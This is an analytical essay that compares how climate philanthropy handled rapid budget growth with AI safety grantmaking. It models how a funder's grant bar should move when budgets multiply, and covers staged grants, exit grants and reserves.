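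The Earth Fund would have to grant about $1.9 billion a year for four years to finish on time. *Jeff Bezos’ $10-billion climate pledge is falling dangerously behind* (Elgin and Alexander, 2026) reports that the fund spent $183 million in 2025 and expected to spend at least $400 million in 2026. The article describes the current pace as roughly half of what the fund needs, but its figures imply less than a quarter.

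A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay. Bezos is worth about $377 billion (John 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). Earth Fund officials told Elgin and Alexander that they take time to understand an area before funding it and care more about long-term impact than about how much they spend. The slow spending alone doesn't show whether the fund has a high funding bar, too few grantmakers or a donor who is in no hurry.

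The field would accept more money than the Earth Fund was giving it. MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, gave more than $1 billion to environmental groups in 2025, over five times what the Earth Fund spent that year. The Earth Fund may still have been right to hold back, because nobody has compared what the two donors' grants achieved.

The philanthropies that made the 2018 pledge kept to schedule much better than Bezos did. *Funding trends 2021* (Desanlis, Matsumae and colleagues, 2021) found that they had allocated $8.2 billion against a target of $6 billion, although this included budgets that boards had approved for years up to 2025. Most of these donors already had staff and grantees, whereas Bezos had to set up a new organisation.

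A safety funder forecasting new money should therefore ask whether the donor has people in place to make grants. The Earth Fund has granted about 3.6% of its pledge per year. At that rate, the $112 billion that Anthropic's founders have promised would result in about $4 billion a year in grants for all causes combined.

### Who received the money

As foundations' climate giving more than tripled between 2015 and 2021, they funded more organisations and gave each one more on average. They supported about 1,400 grantees in 2015 and 2,775 in 2021, according to *Funding trends 2022* (Desanlis, Lau and colleagues, 2022), and the average grantee's income from them rose from about $640,000 to $1.1 million a year.

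The Bezos Earth Fund's grants are larger than Coefficient's AI safety grants. The Earth Fund's *Our Programs* lists 335 grants averaging about $7.2 million, or $5.8 million without the five $100 million grants. Coefficient's average AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, according to Manifund's figures. In November 2026, the Earth Fund announced 15 grants totaling more than $100 million for the Amazon rainforest.

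Many donors also used intermediaries, which collect money from several funders and choose the final grantees. More than 20 philanthropies started the Global Methane Hub in 2021 with $223 million. One guide for donors lists over 65 such intermediaries. They let new donors give a lot without hiring their own experts, but money that reaches an intermediary hasn't necessarily reached anyone doing the work. ClimateWorks' assets grew from $471 million to $533 million during 2024, according to its tax return (ClimateWorks, 2025), although investment gains may explain part of the increase.

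Intermediaries can also leave funding decisions to a few people. Foundations created ClimateWorks in 2008 with pledges of more than $1 billion over five years, roughly doubling annual climate giving. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) says the organization contributed to significant emissions reductions, but that some of its major efforts failed and critics accused it of funding a club of insiders.

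Similar complaints continued as the field grew. From 2016 to 2017, 12 large environmental funders gave only 1.3% of their money to groups working on environmental justice, which means protecting the poor and minority communities most exposed to environmental harm. From 2019 to 2023, about 45% of foundation money was for work in the United States and Europe, but organisations based there received at least 75% of all foundation money, apparently including much of what was meant for poorer countries.

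### Whether the money reached neglected work

The climate data show little sign that a threefold increase in funding pushed funders into areas they had neglected. That shift should happen if funders pay for the best opportunities first, because returns fall in the areas they already support. Clean electricity, forests, and food and agriculture were the three best-funded sectors in every year from 2019 to 2023. Industry produces more than a third of emissions but received 2–3% of the money in each of those years. Its funding rose from $45 million to $130 million, almost exactly in proportion to total funding.

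The regional pattern is similar. Funding for Africa and Latin America rose by 173% and 160%, which Esmaeili and colleagues describe as rapid, but foundation giving as a whole rose by 182%, so both regions' shares fell slightly. In 2024, the United States and Europe received over 70% of the money that foundations directed to a single country or region, up from about 60% over the previous five years.

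Funders may have stayed in the popular areas because returns there fell slowly. Or they may have wanted to move but couldn't. Menon and Dooley list several barriers in poorer regions, including too few potential grantees, limited capacity to check unfamiliar organisations, and boards that restrict where staff can give. These barriers resemble the shortages of grantmakers and projects in AI safety. If they were the main reason, funders kept giving to clean electricity in Europe even though the next dollar there may have done far less good than one for industry in India.

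A neglected area isn't necessarily a better one to fund. China produces about 30% of the world's emissions and received less than 6% of climate philanthropy, according to the 2022 edition of *Funding trends*, but foreign donors have less influence over policy there. A funder would need to compare the likely results of particular grants before deciding that China's share of the funding was too low.

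Some neglected areas did absorb large increases in funding. Foundations gave $30 million to food and agriculture in Africa in 2023 and nearly $80 million in 2024. Funding for work on methane and other short-lived pollutants grew faster than funding for any other sector from 2019 to 2023, helped by joint funds such as the Global Methane Hub. So funders could move into new areas when someone had built an organisation to receive the money.

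### What the extra money achieved

In 2021, ClimateWorks took funders exceeding their pledges as a sign that grantees were ready to absorb large sums, but a funder can also exceed its pledge by making worse grants. Measuring how far returns fell would require comparing what similar funders achieved per dollar before and after funding increased, and no such comparison appears to exist. We therefore can't estimate η from the climate totals.

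Climate funders can count some of their outputs. The Earth Fund says it has granted about $150 million for conservation in the Amazon since 2021, and that this helped support 16 million acres of new conservation areas and secure 14 million acres of Indigenous territory. That is about $5 an acre. But governments also had to recognise these areas, other donors may have contributed, and some of the land might have stayed intact without protection. If the grants made a difference to only one acre in ten, the cost was about $50 for each of those acres.

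The Drive Electric Campaign, a group of funders and more than 240 partner organisations, has a similar problem. It aimed for zero-emission cars to reach 15% of car sales, averaged across China, the United States, Europe and India, and their share passed that level in 2022, four years early. The campaign may have contributed, but government subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped. The target may also have been too easy.

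Giving Green, one of two organisations that look specifically for cost-effective climate donations, judges strategies by their scale, feasibility and room for more funding. It estimates that rerouting 5–10% of flights could cut 80% of the warming from contrails, the heat-trapping clouds that form behind aircraft, for about $1.75 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

That is the cost of rerouting flights, but a donor would usually pay for research or advocacy to persuade airlines to do it. Suppose a $2 million grant has a 10% chance of starting the rerouting a year early, which would avoid 50 million tonnes. The donor pays 40 cents per tonne in expectation, or $4 if the chance is 1%. Emissions are easier to count than reductions in AI risk, but climate funders still have to guess how likely a grant is to change emissions.

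Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs the other well-known fund of this kind. It committed $40 million in 2025 and planned at least as much for 2026, according to its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025). The two organisations search for unusually good opportunities, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of how good the marginal grant is in a field where foundations spend $6 billion a year. Their existence suggests only that some excellent opportunities remained after the money arrived.

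### Changes since 2024

Several large donors have since cut back. Bill Gates's climate organisation, Breakthrough Energy, has cut staff and reduced its advocacy, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative is winding down its climate grants. Sergey Brin's foundation and Steve Ballmer's Rainier Climate have increased their climate grants. Elgin and Alexander report that some donors now avoid funding environmental justice and campaigns against fossil fuels because they fear conflict with the Trump administration.

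The head of a coalition of climate funders told Menon and Dooley that climate giving may be falling. Based on surveys and interviews, Menon and Dooley see early signs of steady or rising funding in 2025. Neither side has complete data yet.

Even if total funding held steady, particular grantees could suffer serious losses, because a group that depended on Gates won't necessarily appeal to Scott. When Breakthrough Energy closed its climate programme in March 2025, Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million to launch a new group, the Innovation Initiative. The Earth Fund had earlier granted far more, $80 million, to a Breakthrough group to promote clean-technology policy. There is little public information on how many other grantees found replacement funding.

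Government cuts can also lower the value of past grants. The Earth Fund committed more than $37 million to help make every American school bus electric by 2030, when federal incentives supported the same goal. The government later delayed or stopped that support. The Earth Fund has since added only $6 million, and electric buses still make up barely more than 1% of the fleet. A grant that looked well above the bar when public money was available may have fallen below it after the election.

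### How AI safety differs

Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety was underfunded because, by its estimate, climate philanthropy was 20 times larger. That gap has narrowed quickly. AI safety funding is expected to be $1.85 billion in 2026, while climate philanthropy was $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024, or about 6 to 10 times as much. AI safety now receives about as much as foundations gave to climate in 2019. In the scenario model described earlier, AI safety funding would reach $6.84 billion in 2028, growing slightly more in two years than foundation giving to climate did in five.

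The ratio is weak evidence about where a safety funder's bar should be. If the two fields were otherwise alike, marginal grants in a field with a twentieth of the money would be 20 times as good under logarithmic returns, or 4.5 times as good if η is 0.5. But the fields address different risks and offer different opportunities. Philanthropy also makes up less than 1% of total climate finance, which has passed $2 trillion a year from public and private sources, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (2026).

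Public money gives climate donors opportunities that safety donors mostly lack. A grant that improves how a government spends a $1 billion subsidy can matter far more than the same grant spent directly on solar panels. Public money also lets other people build on a successful project without further donations. If a safety grant produces a better test for dangerous models, the test may depend on philanthropy for years unless AI companies or governments decide to pay for it.

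Climate also had many more organisations ready to expand. Climate foundations were already supporting about 1,400 grantees in 2015, roughly equal to Abramovitch's estimate of the number of people working full-time on AI safety. When Bezos wanted to give away $500 million quickly, he could choose five large groups with decades of experience. Coefficient, by contrast, gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation with no comparable record.

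## Revising the bar when budgets multiply

AI safety funders have had less time to adjust their bars than climate foundations had. Between 2022 and 2026, their main shortage shifted from good projects to money, and then to grantmakers.

### Plenty, scarcity and plenty again

In May 2022, many funders worried about spending money quickly enough. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) wrote that the FTX Future Fund hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. He thought projects able to use a lot of money had become more valuable, even if they did less good per dollar. He also wanted the effective altruism community to build its capacity to absorb money, since it could decide later not to use that capacity. He expected total funding to grow, though he knew FTX might crash, as it did six months later.

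The new capacity was harder to leave unused than MacAskill had suggested, because it was mostly people who needed salaries. Based mostly on word of mouth, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported in July 2023 that grantmakers had gone from lacking projects to lacking money within a month or two. Commenters thought the change had begun earlier, with FTX's collapse. One said that FTX's money, and the promise of more, had drawn people into the field, so more applicants were now competing for less money. If spending doubles and then returns to its old level, but the number of good projects has grown by half, the right bar ends up 22% higher than before the boom when η is 0.5.

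The 2023 post told applicants that asking for less money might improve their chances. Three years later, Coefficient Giving is encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for more, including for salaries and computing power. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) considered the field far from being limited mainly by money or ideas.

Different funders can be short of different things at the same time. Even in July 2023, one commenter had heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they lacked grantmakers, not money. In late 2026, total giving is at a record high, but two funds open to small donors are winding down. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the Long-Term Future Fund intends to allocate its final balance and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund is making its last round of grants. Some independent researchers may therefore find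 money harder to get than they did when total giving was lower.

In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) roughly guessed that the bar for longtermist work fell from 10 units in 2015 to 2 in 2021, then rose to 3 by July 2022. GiveWell's bar moved less, from about 10 times cash to 7 and then 8. Todd thought a twofold change would rarely affect anyone's decision, but a fivefold or tenfold change might.

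That seems right for someone choosing a career, but a funder with many grants near the bar has to care about smaller changes. When Open Philanthropy reset its bar in early 2023, about 45% of its past grant money no longer qualified. If η is 0.5, a 35% rise in the bar is enough to disqualify that share.

A bar can go out of date within a year. If a field's spending triples in that time and η is 0.5, the right bar falls to 58% of its old level. A funder that kept its old bar would require 1.7 times as much good per dollar as it should.

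### From $1 billion to $5 billion a year

Suppose the field's budget rises from $1 billion to $5 billion a year. The table adds one change at a time.

| What changes | New bar, compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| Spending rises fivefold, with η = 0.5 | 45% |
| Pay also rises, with ε = 1 | 30% |
| Good opportunities also double | 42% |

The first result is 5^−0.5, or about 0.45. When pay rises too, the fivefold budget buys about 2.24 times as many researchers at 2.24 times the pay. The extra research lowers the value of the marginal project to 67% of its old level, and the project also costs 2.24 times as much, so the bar, which is the good that project does per dollar, falls to 30% of its old level. Doubling the number of opportunities at every level of quality multiplies the bar by 2^0.5, or 1.41, raising it to 42%.

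A funder that compared its old estimates with the new, lower bar would approve too much, because most of the fall in the bar comes from higher pay, which also makes the projects more expensive. In the $5 million example, the workshops yielded 5 units per million dollars and set the bar. After all three changes, the bar is 2.1, but the workshops cost 2.24 times as much and yield only 2.2 units per million, so they barely pass. The second tranche of the training programme used to yield 3 units per million, which would clear the new bar, but it now yields 1.3 and still fails.

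The example assumes the money pays for work whose price follows salaries, and that there are enough grantmakers to spend it. It measures η against the amount of research, so higher pay isn't counted twice. It also assumes the new opportunities don't change how many people are willing to work at a given salary.

Finally, it assumes that the funder takes pay as given and compares each grant's results with its cost. This is reasonable for a small funder, but Coefficient provides more than half of the field's money, and its grants can push up pay for everyone. If ε is 1, half of any small increase in the field's budget goes to raises for existing staff, so an extra dollar does half as much good as the bar suggests. This holds both before and after the budget grows, so the percentages don't change, but it gives a dominant funder more reason to save or to buy computing power.

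Changing one input at a time, starting from the 42% result, shows which matters most.

| Input | Range | New bar, compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of decline (η) | 0.25 to 1 | 43% to 40% |
| Elasticity of labour supply (ε) | 0.25 to 4 | 33% to 54% |
| Growth in good opportunities | None to fivefold | 30% to 67% |

The bar depends most on how much opportunities grow. The rate of decline, η, hardly matters here because research and opportunities grow by similar amounts, which leaves the funder at almost the same point on the curve. If opportunities don't grow at all, η matters much more, and the bar falls to 37% of its old level when η is 0.25 and to 20% when η is 1.

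Opportunities and the supply of researchers both take time to grow, so a funder that spends a fivefold increase immediately has to accept a lower bar than one that spends it gradually.

### When funders hold different bars

AI safety funding comes from many donors, and a new donor may have better options than the largest funder's marginal grant. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that outside donors could do 2 to 5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Two of its reasons were that Good Ventures passes over some good opportunities and that many grantees want several donors.

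Some grantees also need a particular kind of donor. A conservative policy group is more persuasive if its money comes from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.

Coefficient added that other donors can correct its mistakes. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making technical safety grants while Coefficient was slow to expand its own. A new donor can do this only if their judgement is good as well as different from Coefficient's.

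Coefficient also argued that AI safety as a whole was underfunded. That is a reason to give to the field, but it applies to Good Ventures' marginal dollar too, so it can't explain why another donor's dollar should do more good than Good Ventures'.

The value of an outside donor's gift depends heavily on how other funders respond. Suppose Good Ventures' bar is 3 units per million dollars, and the donor gives $1 million to a policy group that yields 8 units per million.

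| Good Ventures' response | Extra good from the outside donor's $1M |
|---|---|
| It gives the group $1M more | 13 units |
| It changes nothing | 8 units |
| It gives the group $1M less | 3 units |

In the first row, the group had limited Good Ventures to half of its income, so the gift lets Good Ventures move $1 million from a marginal grant to a better one. That adds 5 units to the donor's own 8, for a total of 13, which is 4.3 times the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant and within the range Coefficient claimed. In the last row, Good Ventures would have filled the gap itself, so the gift frees its money for a marginal grant, which the donor has in effect paid for. A donor should therefore ask what the largest funder would do without the gift, as well as how good the group is.

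Formal matching raises the same question. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 from other donors. The fund told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of an option at least one to three times as good, with the exact threshold depending on how they valued Open Philanthropy's money. If Open Philanthropy's $2 would have done just as much good elsewhere, the match added nothing to the value of a donor's $1.

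Coefficient's multiple has probably changed since October 2025. If Good Ventures' bar has since fallen to 58% of its old level, the same outside opportunities would be 3.5 to 8.7 times as good as its marginal grant. But other donors may already have funded the best ones. Once Anthropic's founders and staff start giving on a large scale, money from outside Good Ventures may no longer be scarce, and grantees would need each new donor less.

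A new donor who copied Good Ventures' bar would probably set it too low for grants that only outsiders can make. The bar might be too high for small, unfamiliar projects, because Coefficient's staff shortage can keep it from funding good ones. A donor with $1 million and plenty of time can spend 20 hours on a $100,000 application.

Projects that other funders have turned down need extra scrutiny. 80,000 Hours warns of adverse selection, meaning that some of the projects still looking for money were rejected for good reasons. Having many independent funders makes the problem worse. If five funders each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, there is a 41% chance that at least one will approve it.

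MacAskill recommended following the majority view when people disagree about whether a project would do harm. But he thought people in the community were generally too cautious, because a single strong objection could stop a plan that most supported. A new donor can reduce the risks of both funding harmful projects and being too cautious by asking why others refused and judging whether the reason applies. The donor should decide differently if the others had no time than if they thought the founder was dishonest.

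### Lowering the bar without lasting damage

If a funder lowers its bar during a boom, some of the grants it adds will fall below the bar when the boom ends. The funder can plan for this when it makes those grants.

One option is to pay grants in stages. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes this for projects that use AI systems to do safety research. The funder might start with $5 million for a year. If the results improve as the project spends more on computing, the funder adds $14 million, and then $108 million if the improvement continues. Both sides agree on the conditions beforehand. If a quarter of projects pass the first stage and half of those pass the second, the funder spends an average of $22 million per project, instead of the $127 million it would spend by committing everything at the start.

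Grantees may learn to improve the agreed measure without making AI safer. The Apollo post accepts this risk and says that the funder should stop the programme if every measure becomes distorted. But the funder will notice the distortion only if someone examines the research itself. Paying independent experts to do that before releasing $108 million would cost very little by comparison.

Smaller grants can have milestones too. One of the ordinary options Hazell lists for grantmakers is to make the second half of a grant depend on them. Milestones work less well for policy groups, because a good group can miss its target when an election goes the wrong way.

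If a project has no natural milestone, the funder can instead say at the start that it expects to pay for only two years. The grantee can then hire on fixed contracts and look for other donors early. Very short grants work poorly, because a researcher with three months of funding may spend much of that time looking for the next job.

A large expansion is hard to reverse even when the grantee is excellent. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI is more than double what it gave Epoch over the previous four years combined, and Epoch is using it to roughly triple its capacity. If Coefficient's support later returned to its old level, Epoch would have to find other money or lay off many of the people it had hired.

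When a funder stops supporting a grantee, it can make an exit grant, a last payment that gives the grantee time to find other donors or close in an orderly way. A FAR.AI staff member commenting on the July 2023 post credited Open Philanthropy with doing this. An exit grant usually falls below the bar if it is judged only by the work it pays for. Its main benefit is that people will be more willing to join the next risky project if they expect a few months' notice. A funder that wants this benefit should announce its policy before people decide whether to join.

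Reserves make cuts smaller. Suppose a funder receives $5 billion this year and doesn't know what it will receive next year. If it spends everything and then receives only $2 billion, it has to cut spending by 60%. If it holds back $1 billion, it spends $4 billion and then $3 billion, a cut of 25%. With η at 0.5 and nothing else changing, the reserve raises the total good done over the two years by about 2%. If next year's budget is $5 billion again, holding back the $1 billion lowers the total by about 0.5%. The reserve is worth having if the chance of the smaller budget is above about 22%, even before counting the disruption it avoids. These figures ignore investment returns and the chance that money stops being useful.

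A funder can also leave money unspent for longer, but the Long-Term Future Fund generally chose not to. It planned to look for more applications and lower its bar if it received a windfall, and to raise the bar if donations fell. Its managers said they weren't experts on when to spend, couldn't invest aggressively, and had donors who disliked seeing money sit idle. These are good reasons for a small fund whose donors can save the money themselves.

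They apply less to a foundation that manages its own capital. Coefficient argues for spending early because organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. That supports funding organisations that can grow well, but not making a grant that would do less good than saving the money.

### Signs that the bar is in the wrong place

A funder can't observe the right bar, but it can look for signs that its own is too low or too high. Each sign has other possible causes.

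| Sign | The bar may be | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak projects keep getting renewals | Too low | They are long shots that need more time |
| Pay rises faster than the number of staff | Too low | AI companies are hiring the same people |
| Other funders had turned down most new grantees | Too low | Those funders had no time or couldn't fund that kind of work |
| Money piles up | Too high | The funder lacks grantmakers or is saving on purpose |
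| Rejected applicants do well with other donors' money | Too high | People notice the successes and forget the failures |
| Respected groups have funding gaps | Too high | They are waiting in a queue or want other donors |
| The funder rejects almost everyone | Too high | Most of the applications are weak |

In 2022, MacAskill worried about grant renewals. Unprofitable companies eventually close, but a mediocre charity can continue for as long as donors pay, and this is more likely when funding is plentiful. A funder could test for this by asking whether it would make each renewal if the same proposal came from strangers. The funder would have to allow for what the grantee has learned, or it would end too many projects that are about to improve.

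The rejection rate is probably the least informative sign of where a fund's bar is. The Future Fund rejected over 95% of the applications to its open call while it was struggling to spend money quickly enough. A well-advertised fund can attract thousands of weak proposals, which raises its rejection rate even though its bar hasn't moved.

Several signs can also share one cause. In 2026, Coefficient says it is turning down good proposals, and Muehlhauser has described money sitting unspent for another year. Both could mean its bar is too high, but a shortage of grantmakers would produce the same signs. If Coefficient worked through its backlog of proposals and money still went unspent, a high bar would become the more likely explanation, unless Coefficient was saving deliberately.
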